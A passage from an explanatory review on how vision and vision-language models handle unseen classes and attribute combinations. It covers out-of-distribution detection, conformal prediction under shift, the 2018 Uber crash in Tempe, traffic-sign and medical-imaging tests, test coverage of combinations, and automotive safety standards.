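All these measurements use pictures whose true class is on the list. A novelty detector, usually called an out-of-distribution detector, is meant to detect when the class is missing. It should flag an unfamiliar input, whereas a compositional recogniser should accept and name it. These aims conflict when a model trained on photographs of lions and sketches of other animals is given a sketch of a lion. If the detector flags every such sketch, the user loses the correct answers, but if it accepts them all, the user gets no warning about the wrong ones.

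Benchmarks differ on whether a detector should flag a known class when the image itself is unfamiliar. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) counts a familiar class in a new style as familiar, so a good detector accepts it. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) counts a scan of a known eye disease as an input to flag if it comes from a different type of device or is of poor quality. The same behaviour could therefore score well on one benchmark and badly on the other. Which rule makes sense depends on how accurate the recogniser is on such images, and neither benchmark considers that accuracy when defining what to flag.

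Researchers have also tried detecting unseen classes as a step towards naming them. In generalised zero-shot learning, *Domain segmentation and adjustment for generalized zero-shot learning* (2020) uses a novelty detector to separate pictures of unseen classes from pictures of seen ones before naming both. This can help avoid the bias towards seen classes, though Chao and colleagues had found such detectors less effective than lowering the scores of seen classes.

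*Open World Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* (Mancini, Naeem and colleagues, 2021) estimates how feasible each unseen attribute-object pair is and can remove implausible pairs from the list of possible labels. This estimate applies to the label and not the picture, so it might rule out "hairy tomato", but it doesn't indicate when the model has mistaken a sliced tomato for a ripe one.

### How well CLIP-based detectors work

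Detectors built on CLIP need only the names of the familiar classes, not pictures of them. The basic method, maximum concept matching, comes from *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (2022). It compares a picture with the prompt for each familiar class, applies a softmax with an adjustable scale to the similarity scores, and flags the picture if the highest probability is below a threshold. This works because a picture of a familiar class usually matches one prompt much better than the average prompt, while other pictures match all the prompts about equally. The method would not flag the zebra in the earlier example, because it matches "horse" much better than the other prompts.

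Noda and colleagues tested this method and eight others. They measured how often a detector rated a random familiar picture as more familiar than a random novel one, so guessing scores 50%. In the easiest test, the novel pictures came from very different collections, such as textures. In a harder one, they split ImageNet so that closely related classes fell on opposite sides. Dalmatians, for example, were familiar and Great Pyrenees dogs were novel. They then added variants of ImageNet with other styles and lower image quality, for both familiar and novel classes. Two more tests used wildlife cameras and satellite images. NegLabel adds labels for things outside the familiar classes, and NegPrompt learns prompts for such things from pictures of the familiar classes.

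| | very different pictures | related classes | related classes, new styles | wildlife cameras | satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maximum concept matching | 90.5 | 74.3 | 68.8 | 76.4 | 52.8 |
| NegLabel | 94.8 | 72.2 | 68.5 | 78.7 | 53.7 |
| NegPrompt | 92.7 | 81.0 | 75.1 | 57.6 | 56.3 |

A score of 74.3% means that when the basic method compares a novel picture with a familiar one, it rates the novel one as more familiar about a quarter of the time. Adding new styles lowered every method's score by 3.7 to 7.3 points. No method was best in every test, and on satellite images none did much better than guessing.

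More accurate classifiers were not always better at detecting unseen classes. On pictures from familiar wildlife cameras, a tuned model called LoCoOp raised accuracy on the listed animals from 7.6% to 45.4%, but its detection score was 65.5%, 11 points lower than the basic method scored without tuning. Developers therefore have to test detection separately from accuracy.

In these tests, "novel" only means that the class is not on the list. CLIP was very probably trained on pictures of both dalmatians and Great Pyrenees dogs, so the results do not show how it would respond to something absent from its pretraining data.

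### Missing combinations and unknown values

The closest test to unseen combinations used networks trained for the purpose, not CLIP. In *Multi-Attribute Open Set Recognition*, Saranrittichai, Mummadi and colleagues (2022) trained networks to name two attributes, such as a digit's shape and colour, and to report a separate confidence for each. The test pictures included shapes and colours absent from training. A good network would recognise, for example, that a digit has a known shape but an unknown colour.

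One study varied how many combinations of known values appeared in training. The first version included all of them, the second paired each value with about two others, and the third gave each shape a single colour. Networks received a combined score for naming known values and rejecting unknown ones. For one of the strongest methods, the score on coloured digits fell from 78.7% in the first version to 52.7% in the second and 49.9% in the third. On photographs of objects against plain colours, it fell from 77.6% to 53.9% and 38.5%. A measure of detection alone showed a similar trend. On the digits, the loss was mainly in shape, with little in colour.

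Saranrittichai and colleagues found that the confidence for one attribute depended on the other. If every red digit in training was a 0, a network may be confident about the shape of any red digit, even when that shape is unknown, because the red is familiar. Giving each attribute its own network did not prevent the decline. The same gaps in the training data that cause errors on new combinations can therefore make confidence a less reliable warning.

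This experiment tests whether a network detects unknown values after training on few combinations. It does not separately report whether confidence is accurate on new combinations of known values, such as a red 6. A literature search found no study that measures calibration error on such combinations alone.

### Returning a set of labels

Conformal prediction gives the user a set of labels instead of one label with a probability. The set is built to include the right label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models*, applied the usual procedure to CLIP. It needs *N* labelled pictures for calibration and an accepted error rate α:

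1. Give each calibration picture a score that is higher when the model does worse, for example 1 minus the probability of the true label.
2. Sort the scores and take the one at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold.
3. For a new picture, return every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration pictures and α at 0.1, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.96, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 4%. In the earlier example, "horse" has 94.7%, "cow" 4.7% and "dog" 0.6%, so the model returns horse and cow.

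If the new picture comes from the same source as the calibration pictures, the score of its true label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This guarantee holds even if the classifier is inaccurate, because the sets become larger.

The argument requires the calibration and test pictures to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. Unseen combinations break this condition when the calibration pictures show only seen ones. The model will tend to give the true labels of new combinations lower probabilities. If the true label falls below the 4% cut-off for 30% of these pictures, the sets include it for only 70% of them, whatever rate the developer chose. Calibrating on labelled pictures of the new combinations would restore the guarantee, but recognition by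 composition is supposed to work without them. If the true class is not on the list of candidate labels, no set can include it.

Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues met the condition by calibrating on half of each test collection and testing on the other half. Across 15 datasets, coverage (the share of sets that included the right label) was almost exactly the intended 90%, even though CLIP's top answer was right for only 63.8% of pictures. The sets contained 5.5 to 9.9 labels on average, depending on how they computed the scores. Their method, Conf-OT, adjusts the predictions for all the pictures together so that each class appears about as often as in the calibration labels. This reduced the average to between 4.4 and 7.6 labels.

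Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, deliberately broke the condition by calibrating CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP on ImageNet photographs, with a coverage target of 90%, and testing them on other collections. With the most robust scoring method, coverage on sketches was still about 86% for all three models. On photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, it was 82% for CLIP, 74% for SigLIP and 65% for OpenCLIP.

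Coverage on sketches was much lower for some classes than the average. For 10% to 12% of classes, it was below 70%, which would almost never happen by chance with 50 sketches per class and a valid method. In the worst classes, the sets never included the right label. The average stayed high because the sets nearly always included the right label when the model's first choice was correct. When the first choice was wrong, which is when a user most needs the alternatives, the sets included the right label only 65% to 75% of the time.

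Developers could not have identified the failing classes from photographs. For CLIP, coverage of a class in sketches correlated at 0.70 with accuracy on sketches of that class, but only at 0.14 with accuracy on photographs of it. For the same reason, using photographs to set a separate threshold for each class did not help. Conf-OT brought average coverage back to 89% or 90% but left the worst classes at zero coverage. Raising the coverage target to 99.9% lifted CLIP's worst class only to 31%, with prediction sets that averaged 453 of the 1,000 labels. The only correction that substantially helped the worst classes needed labelled sketches of every class.

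Sketches are a change of domain, and CLIP's pretraining data probably included sketches of many of these classes, so the audit does not isolate unseen combinations. The search found no conformal study that does. Researchers could run one on Kempf and colleagues' models, which were trained on sketches of 330 classes but not of lions. They could calibrate on held-out sketches of the 330 classes and count how often the prediction sets for lion sketches include "lion".

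## What does this mean for safety-critical perception?

In March 2018, a test vehicle that Uber was developing to drive itself struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The official investigation is NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, is the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents.) Investigators used the vehicle's own records to reconstruct how the system labelled the woman in the last seconds before the impact:

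| seconds before impact | label | predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | not moving |
| 4.2 | vehicle | not moving |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | not moving |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | not moving, partly in the car's way |
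| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

"Other" meant an unknown object. The system never labelled her a pedestrian.

The label mattered because the system used it to predict where an object would go. It generally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated an "other" object as stationary. It could predict from a pedestrian's movement that they would cross away from a crosswalk, but only while it kept labelling them a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the system also stopped using the object's earlier positions.

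Suppose a person is 5.4 metres to the side of the car's path at one moment and 4 metres a second later. The person is approaching at 1.4 metres per second and will reach the path in just under three seconds. If the system discards the first position, it can't calculate the person's speed from the one that remains. In Tempe, the sensors kept locating the woman, but the system repeatedly lost the evidence that she was walking across the road.

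When the system predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds remained. Uber had programmed it to hold back emergency braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and then to brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. By then hard braking could not prevent it, so the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently 0.2 seconds before the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

### Did an unfamiliar combination cause the crash?

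The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The contributing factors it listed include Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of operators, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, and an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully at any point in the next 1.9 seconds.

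The changing labels suggest another explanation. If Uber's training data showed pedestrians only without bicycles and bicycles only with riders, a person pushing a bicycle was an unseen combination, and the system may have failed for the same reason as the networks in controlled experiments. The NTSB's investigation does not establish this, and none of its findings concerns the training data. It was also dark, and most of the labels came from lidar, a laser scanner that gets few reflections from a distant person, so the system might have been just as unsure about a pedestrian without a bicycle. To tell the two explanations apart, investigators would need to know how many people pushing bicycles the training data contained, and how often the system recognised such people compared with other pedestrians at the same distance and in the same light.

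Part of the failure came from the system's design rather than missing data. The system was not designed to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times and operators reported occasionally meeting people who did. After the crash, Uber added this expectation and made the system keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. It also labelled the woman a pedestrian, so the simulation does not show how much each change contributed. But her sideways movement could be measured whatever her label, so the wrong label did not have to lead to the wrong prediction.

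A search for accident investigations from 2025 and 2026 found none that established that an unfamiliar combination caused a failure. This is weak evidence that such failures are rare, because investigators can identify one only if they know what the training data contained. Most of what is known about unseen classes in driving and medicine therefore comes from tests.

### Traffic signs from other places

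Traffic signs should be among the easier unseen classes to recognise, because they combine a limited stock of shapes, colours and symbols, and each has an official drawing. In *Prototypical Priors*, Jetley, Romera-Paredes and colleagues (2015) converted each drawing into 3,888 numbers that record the directions of its edges, then trained a network to map photographs of a sign to the numbers for its drawing. Because the drawing serves as the class description, adding a new sign requires only its drawing.

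One study repeatedly split the 43 classes in a collection of German traffic signs at random into 33 seen and 10 unseen classes. On the unseen signs, the network's accuracy was on average 5.48% higher than that of an earlier method, which represents a new sign as a weighted mixture of seen ones. But the network only had to choose among the 10 unseen classes, whereas a car would also encounter the other 33. In a separate trial, accuracy on seen and unseen signs rose together early in training, but after a certain point, one improved while the other got worse.

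Traffic signs with the same meaning can look different in different countries, so a model trained in one country may fail in another. Gan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-domain Multi-step Thinking*, tested whether general-purpose models can read signs without training on local photographs. They first used GPT-4o, a chat model that accepts images, without added descriptions. They then had it describe each sign's shape, colour and composition from the official drawing, and gave it these descriptions when it classified the photographs.

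The full method adds descriptions of how similar signs differ, for pairs that experts picked out. When the whole road scene is available, it also adds a description of the surroundings. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | CLIP | GPT-4o alone | with descriptions of each sign | full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 24 | 89 | 92 | 93 |
| Belgium | 20 | 83 | 86 | 88 |
| China | 29 | 74 | 93 | 97 |
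| Sapporo, Japan | 27 | 57 | 86 | 89 |
| Yokohama, Japan | 14 | 49 | 82 | 85 |

GPT-4o's 89% accuracy on German signs is weak evidence of composition, because the photographs come from a widely used public collection that may well be in its training data. The Yokohama results are more informative. Descriptions of shape, colour and composition raised accuracy there by 33 percentage points without extra photographs, so the model could evidently use such parts once it had the right list. The full method still misread about one sign in seven.

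Familiarity may not fully explain the gap between countries. The German and Belgian photographs were already cropped to the sign, while the researchers had to crop the other countries' signs from road scenes. They also tested only random subsets of the German, Belgian and Chinese collections, because of limits on how often they could query the models.

### Recognising the conditions for automated driving

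An automated car must also recognise whether it should be driving itself. Developers define an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. Uber's rules for Tempe, for example, excluded highways, heavy rain and snow. Outside its domain, a car should refuse to start automated driving or fall back safely, such as by stopping at the roadside. The list of conditions is long and changes over time, so training a separate detector for each one is expensive.

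Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested whether vision-language models can recognise these conditions from their names and definitions. They collected ten photographs for each of 232 concepts, including road markings, signs, scenery, weather and hazards such as signs that are hard to read. They measured recall, the share of photographs for which the model's answer included the labelled concept:

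| | all concepts | road markings | weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 72% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 68% | 72% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67% | 62% | 77% |
| Molmo-72B | 45% | 46% | 32% |

These scores depend heavily on the prompt. With a plain list of all 232 concepts, GPT-4o's recall was 40%. When the researchers split the list among five prompts, each for a different kind of expert, recall rose to 59%. Adding definitions and step-by-step criteria raised it to 73% (72% in the repeat run shown in the table). Asking the model to check its own answers lowered recall to 36%, below the plain list. The researchers chose the best prompt using the same photographs, so the final scores may be slightly too high.

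Ünal and colleagues conclude that a model with 73% recall is not good enough for a car to rely on alone, but could help people audit routes in advance. Recall does not count false alarms, which matter because an unnecessary stop in dense traffic can be dangerous. In a second test, on broader categories such as roads and buildings, Gemini found 97.7% of the labelled objects, but only 71% of its detections were correct.

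The main test covers single concepts, mostly in daylight, and does not measure whether a model recognises several conditions together. If a scene had three relevant conditions and a model recognised each independently 73% of the time, it would recognise all three only 39% of the time. Unusual combinations could lower this further. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better.

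### Unseen combinations and findings in medical images

A medical image can be described by the type of scan, the part of the body and the task, such as detecting a tumour. A hospital might have many lung X-rays and many abdominal CT scans, but few lung CT scans. Zhenyang Cai and colleagues studied such gaps in *On the Compositional Generalization of Multimodal LLMs for Medical Imaging* (2024). They assembled 106 medical datasets, trained models on some combinations of scan type, body part and task, and tested them on other combinations.

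The researchers found that the models could use what they had learned from related combinations to interpret unseen ones, and identified this as one of the main reasons why training a model on many medical tasks together improves its results. This is encouraging for rare combinations that share values with common ones. But the models had already been trained on large general collections, so "unseen" means only that a combination was absent from the medical training that followed. The three values in each combination also leave out many differences between hospitals, such as the make of scanner, the patients and the way staff take the images.

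Describing a disease by its parts is harder. The CXR-LT challenges are public competitions for models that read chest X-rays. The 2024 competition introduced a test on findings that had no labelled training images. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the latest competition. Teams trained on 142,928 X-rays from a Spanish collection, with labels for 30 findings. A second test covered six other findings, including scoliosis (a sideways curve of the spine) and goitre (an enlarged thyroid gland).

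The main metric was mean average precision. For each finding, the organisers ranked the images by the model's score. At each true case, they calculated the share of images ranked so far that had the finding, then averaged these shares to get the average precision. For example, if there are two true cases and the model ranks them first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. The final score is the mean of the average precisions for all the findings.

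The best score was 0.5854 on the 30 seen findings and 0.4315 on the six unseen ones. The two tests used different findings and different images, so the gap between the scores does not isolate the effect of having no labelled images. A random ranking scores roughly the share of images that have the finding, and this share varies between tests. The test of unseen findings included 79 images from a US collection, each with at least one of the six findings, so a random ranking of those images would score about 0.17 or more. The team that came third in this test reported a score of 0.2235.

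The winning model matched X-rays to written prompts, as CLIP does. Its developers had pretrained it on MIMIC-CXR, a US collection of X-rays with radiologists' reports. The rules barred teams from training on images labelled with the six findings, but reports in a large collection very probably mention scoliosis, so the model's training text may have included some of the "unseen" findings. The test also does not show whether the model recognised scoliosis by combining "spine" with "curved" or from examples in its training data.

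The labels are uncertain too. Two radiologists initially disagreed about 49 of the 79 US images, and a third decided that these images showed one of the findings. The best score on the seen findings also fell from 0.5854 to 0.5292 when Dong and colleagues slightly resized and shifted the test images and added noise to some.

### Checking which combinations a test covers

A single score for a whole test can hide a combination on which a model always fails. If one combination makes up 100 of a million test images and the model gets half of them wrong, its overall error rate rises by only 0.005 percentage points. To find such failures, developers have to list the combinations and check which ones their test includes.

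Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Three kinds of weather, three kinds of road user and three kinds of lighting already make 27 combinations. Pairwise coverage is a weaker requirement, in which every pair of values from different factors appears together at least once. In this case, nine scenes are enough. Each cell in the table gives the lighting for one scene:

| | pedestrian | cyclist | person pushing a bicycle |
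|---|---|---|---|
| clear | day | dusk | night |
| rain | dusk | night | day |
| snow | night | day | dusk |

Every cell contains a scene, so every kind of weather appears with every road user. Each row and each column has all three kinds of lighting, so every kind of weather and every road user also appears in each kind of lighting. Each of the nine scenes covers three pairs, so together they cover all 27. One of the scenes is a person pushing a bicycle on a clear night, as in Tempe.

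The idea comes from software testing. In 2004, Richard Kuhn, Dolores Wallace and Albert Gallo examined reports of software failures and found that most depended on one or two conditions, and none on more than six. Testing all pairs can therefore find many faults with few tests, but it can miss failures that require three conditions at once. For example, no scene in the table shows a person pushing a bicycle in rain at night, although each pair of these conditions appears in some scene.

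A vision model may recognise one cyclist in snow and miss the next because they differ in clothing, distance or posture, whereas ordinary software usually gives the same result under the same conditions. Testing one image for each pair of object and condition can reveal a failure, but it gives almost no information about how often the model fails.

Developers can make the same table for their training data. If embeddings were exactly additive, images of these nine combinations would determine the embeddings of the other 18. But nine is only 33% of the 27 combinations, and Uselis and colleagues' networks usually needed far more. The table can show developers where to collect more images, but filling each pair once does not guarantee generalisation. Filling only some of the gaps can do harm, as partial exposure to sketches did for some CLIP models.

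Coverage of the table also measures only how thoroughly the developers tested the situations they thought of. If they had used only pedestrians, cyclists and cars as the headings for road users, they could have covered every combination without including anyone pushing a bicycle.

### How many images each combination needs

Even for a listed combination, showing that errors are rare takes many images. If a model's true error rate is *p*, the chance that it makes no errors on *n* independent images is

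$$(1-p)^n$$

The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher rate would make a test without errors even less likely. Solving for *p* gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 images without an error, a developer can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. Claiming a rate below 1 in 10,000 for one combination takes about 30,000 images of that combination, all classified correctly. If the model makes a single error, the number of images needed rises to about 47,000. Making the same claim for each of the 27 combinations takes about 810,000 images without an error.

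The tests above are far smaller. Even if a model had recognised all ten photographs of one of Ünal and colleagues' concepts, its true error rate on that concept could have been as high as 26%.

The images must also be independent. A camera that records 30 frames per second collects 30,000 frames in under 17 minutes, but if they all show the same cyclist in the same snowfall, they are closer to one trial than to 30,000. Collecting enough separate encounters with a rare combination may be impossible. If a car meets a person pushing a bicycle through snow at night once every 10,000 kilometres, 30,000 encounters would take 300 million kilometres.

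Developers can stage or simulate scenes to get many examples of a rare combination, but the test results then apply to those staged or simulated scenes. A model could classify 30,000 simulated cyclists correctly and still fail on real ones, because moving from simulation to photographs is itself a domain shift.

### What the safety standards ask

Two international standards for road vehicles deal with these problems. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. The crash in Tempe is an example, since the driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The standard classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. Developers following it look for the conditions that trigger unsafe behaviour, reduce the risk in known hazardous scenarios, and search for unknown ones. They must then argue that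 the remaining risk is acceptable.

A table of combinations can help with this search for unknown scenarios by showing which combinations nobody has tested, such as a person pushing a bicycle in rain at night. Scenarios whose factors are missing from the table stay unknown, so developers also need to drive on real roads, study accidents and monitor vehicles after release.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is specific to AI in road vehicles. It treats training and test data as part of the safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough. Developers must set requirements for their datasets, check that the data represents the intended conditions of use, and analyse how gaps or wrong labels could lead to unsafe outputs. Combination coverage can serve as evidence under this standard too.

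Under both standards, developers set and justify their own numerical targets, and neither standard specifies a coverage percentage that would make a vision model safe. This is reasonable, because no single percentage was enough in every experiment. But two developers could follow the same standard and test very different numbers of combinations.

### Fallbacks that do not need the right class

Since no test can cover everything, a safe design has to limit the harm when recognition fails. For driving, one option is to detect obstacles without classifying them. A car can measure the distance to nearby surfaces with lidar, radar or a pair of cameras, and avoid any solid object in its path. Hernán Badino, Uwe Franke and David Pfeiffer described an early version in 2009. Their "stixels" represent the scene ahead as thin vertical sticks on the road, each with a distance and a height but no class.

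The Tempe crash shows that detecting an unnamed object is not enough. Uber's system could label an object as unknown, but it treated such objects as stationary. A fallback that doesn't rely on classes must also estimate an object's movement and keep its earlier positions, whatever its label. The class is still useful for predicting what a stationary object will do, since a child standing at the kerb may run into the road and a litter bin of the same size will not.

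Class-free detection also raises false alarms. Steam, spray and plastic bags can look like obstacles, and braking hard for them can cause a rear-end collision. Uber said it delayed emergency braking by one second because of false alarms. After the crash, it removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms, but by then its maximum test speed was 25 mph, down from 45 mph.

A second, independent braking system offers some protection when the first one fails. The Volvo in Tempe came with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but Uber had switched it off to avoid interference between the two systems' radars. Thatcham Research, a British test organisation, later recreated the crash with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. With Volvo's braking system switched on, the car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. The NTSB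 concludes that switching the system off without fully replacing it increased the risk of the tests. A second system trained on similar data helps less, because both systems may fail on the same combinations.

Many designs rely on a person as the last safeguard. The operator in Tempe spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone. The NTSB describes such distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop paying attention because a system usually works. A warning from the model would help, but neither its confidence nor a novelty detector is reliable enough on unfamiliar inputs to be the only signal for a person to take over.

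In medicine, there is usually more time for a person to check. A model can pass every image to a radiologist and only suggest which ones to read first, so a missed finding delays the diagnosis but does not prevent it. The risk is greater if the model decides which images the radiologist can skip. One team in the 2026 chest X-ray challenge first used a network to separate normal from abnormal images, then labelled the normal ones without further analysis. If that network mistook a rare finding for normal anatomy, the image would never be checked for specific diseases.

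The training labels could make this mistake more likely. In the challenge data, an image whose only abnormalities are outside the 30 listed findings has a zero for every finding. Dong and colleagues warn that images with all zeros are not confirmed to be normal. A hospital using a model trained on these labels would therefore still have to send X-rays with no predicted finding to a radiologist.
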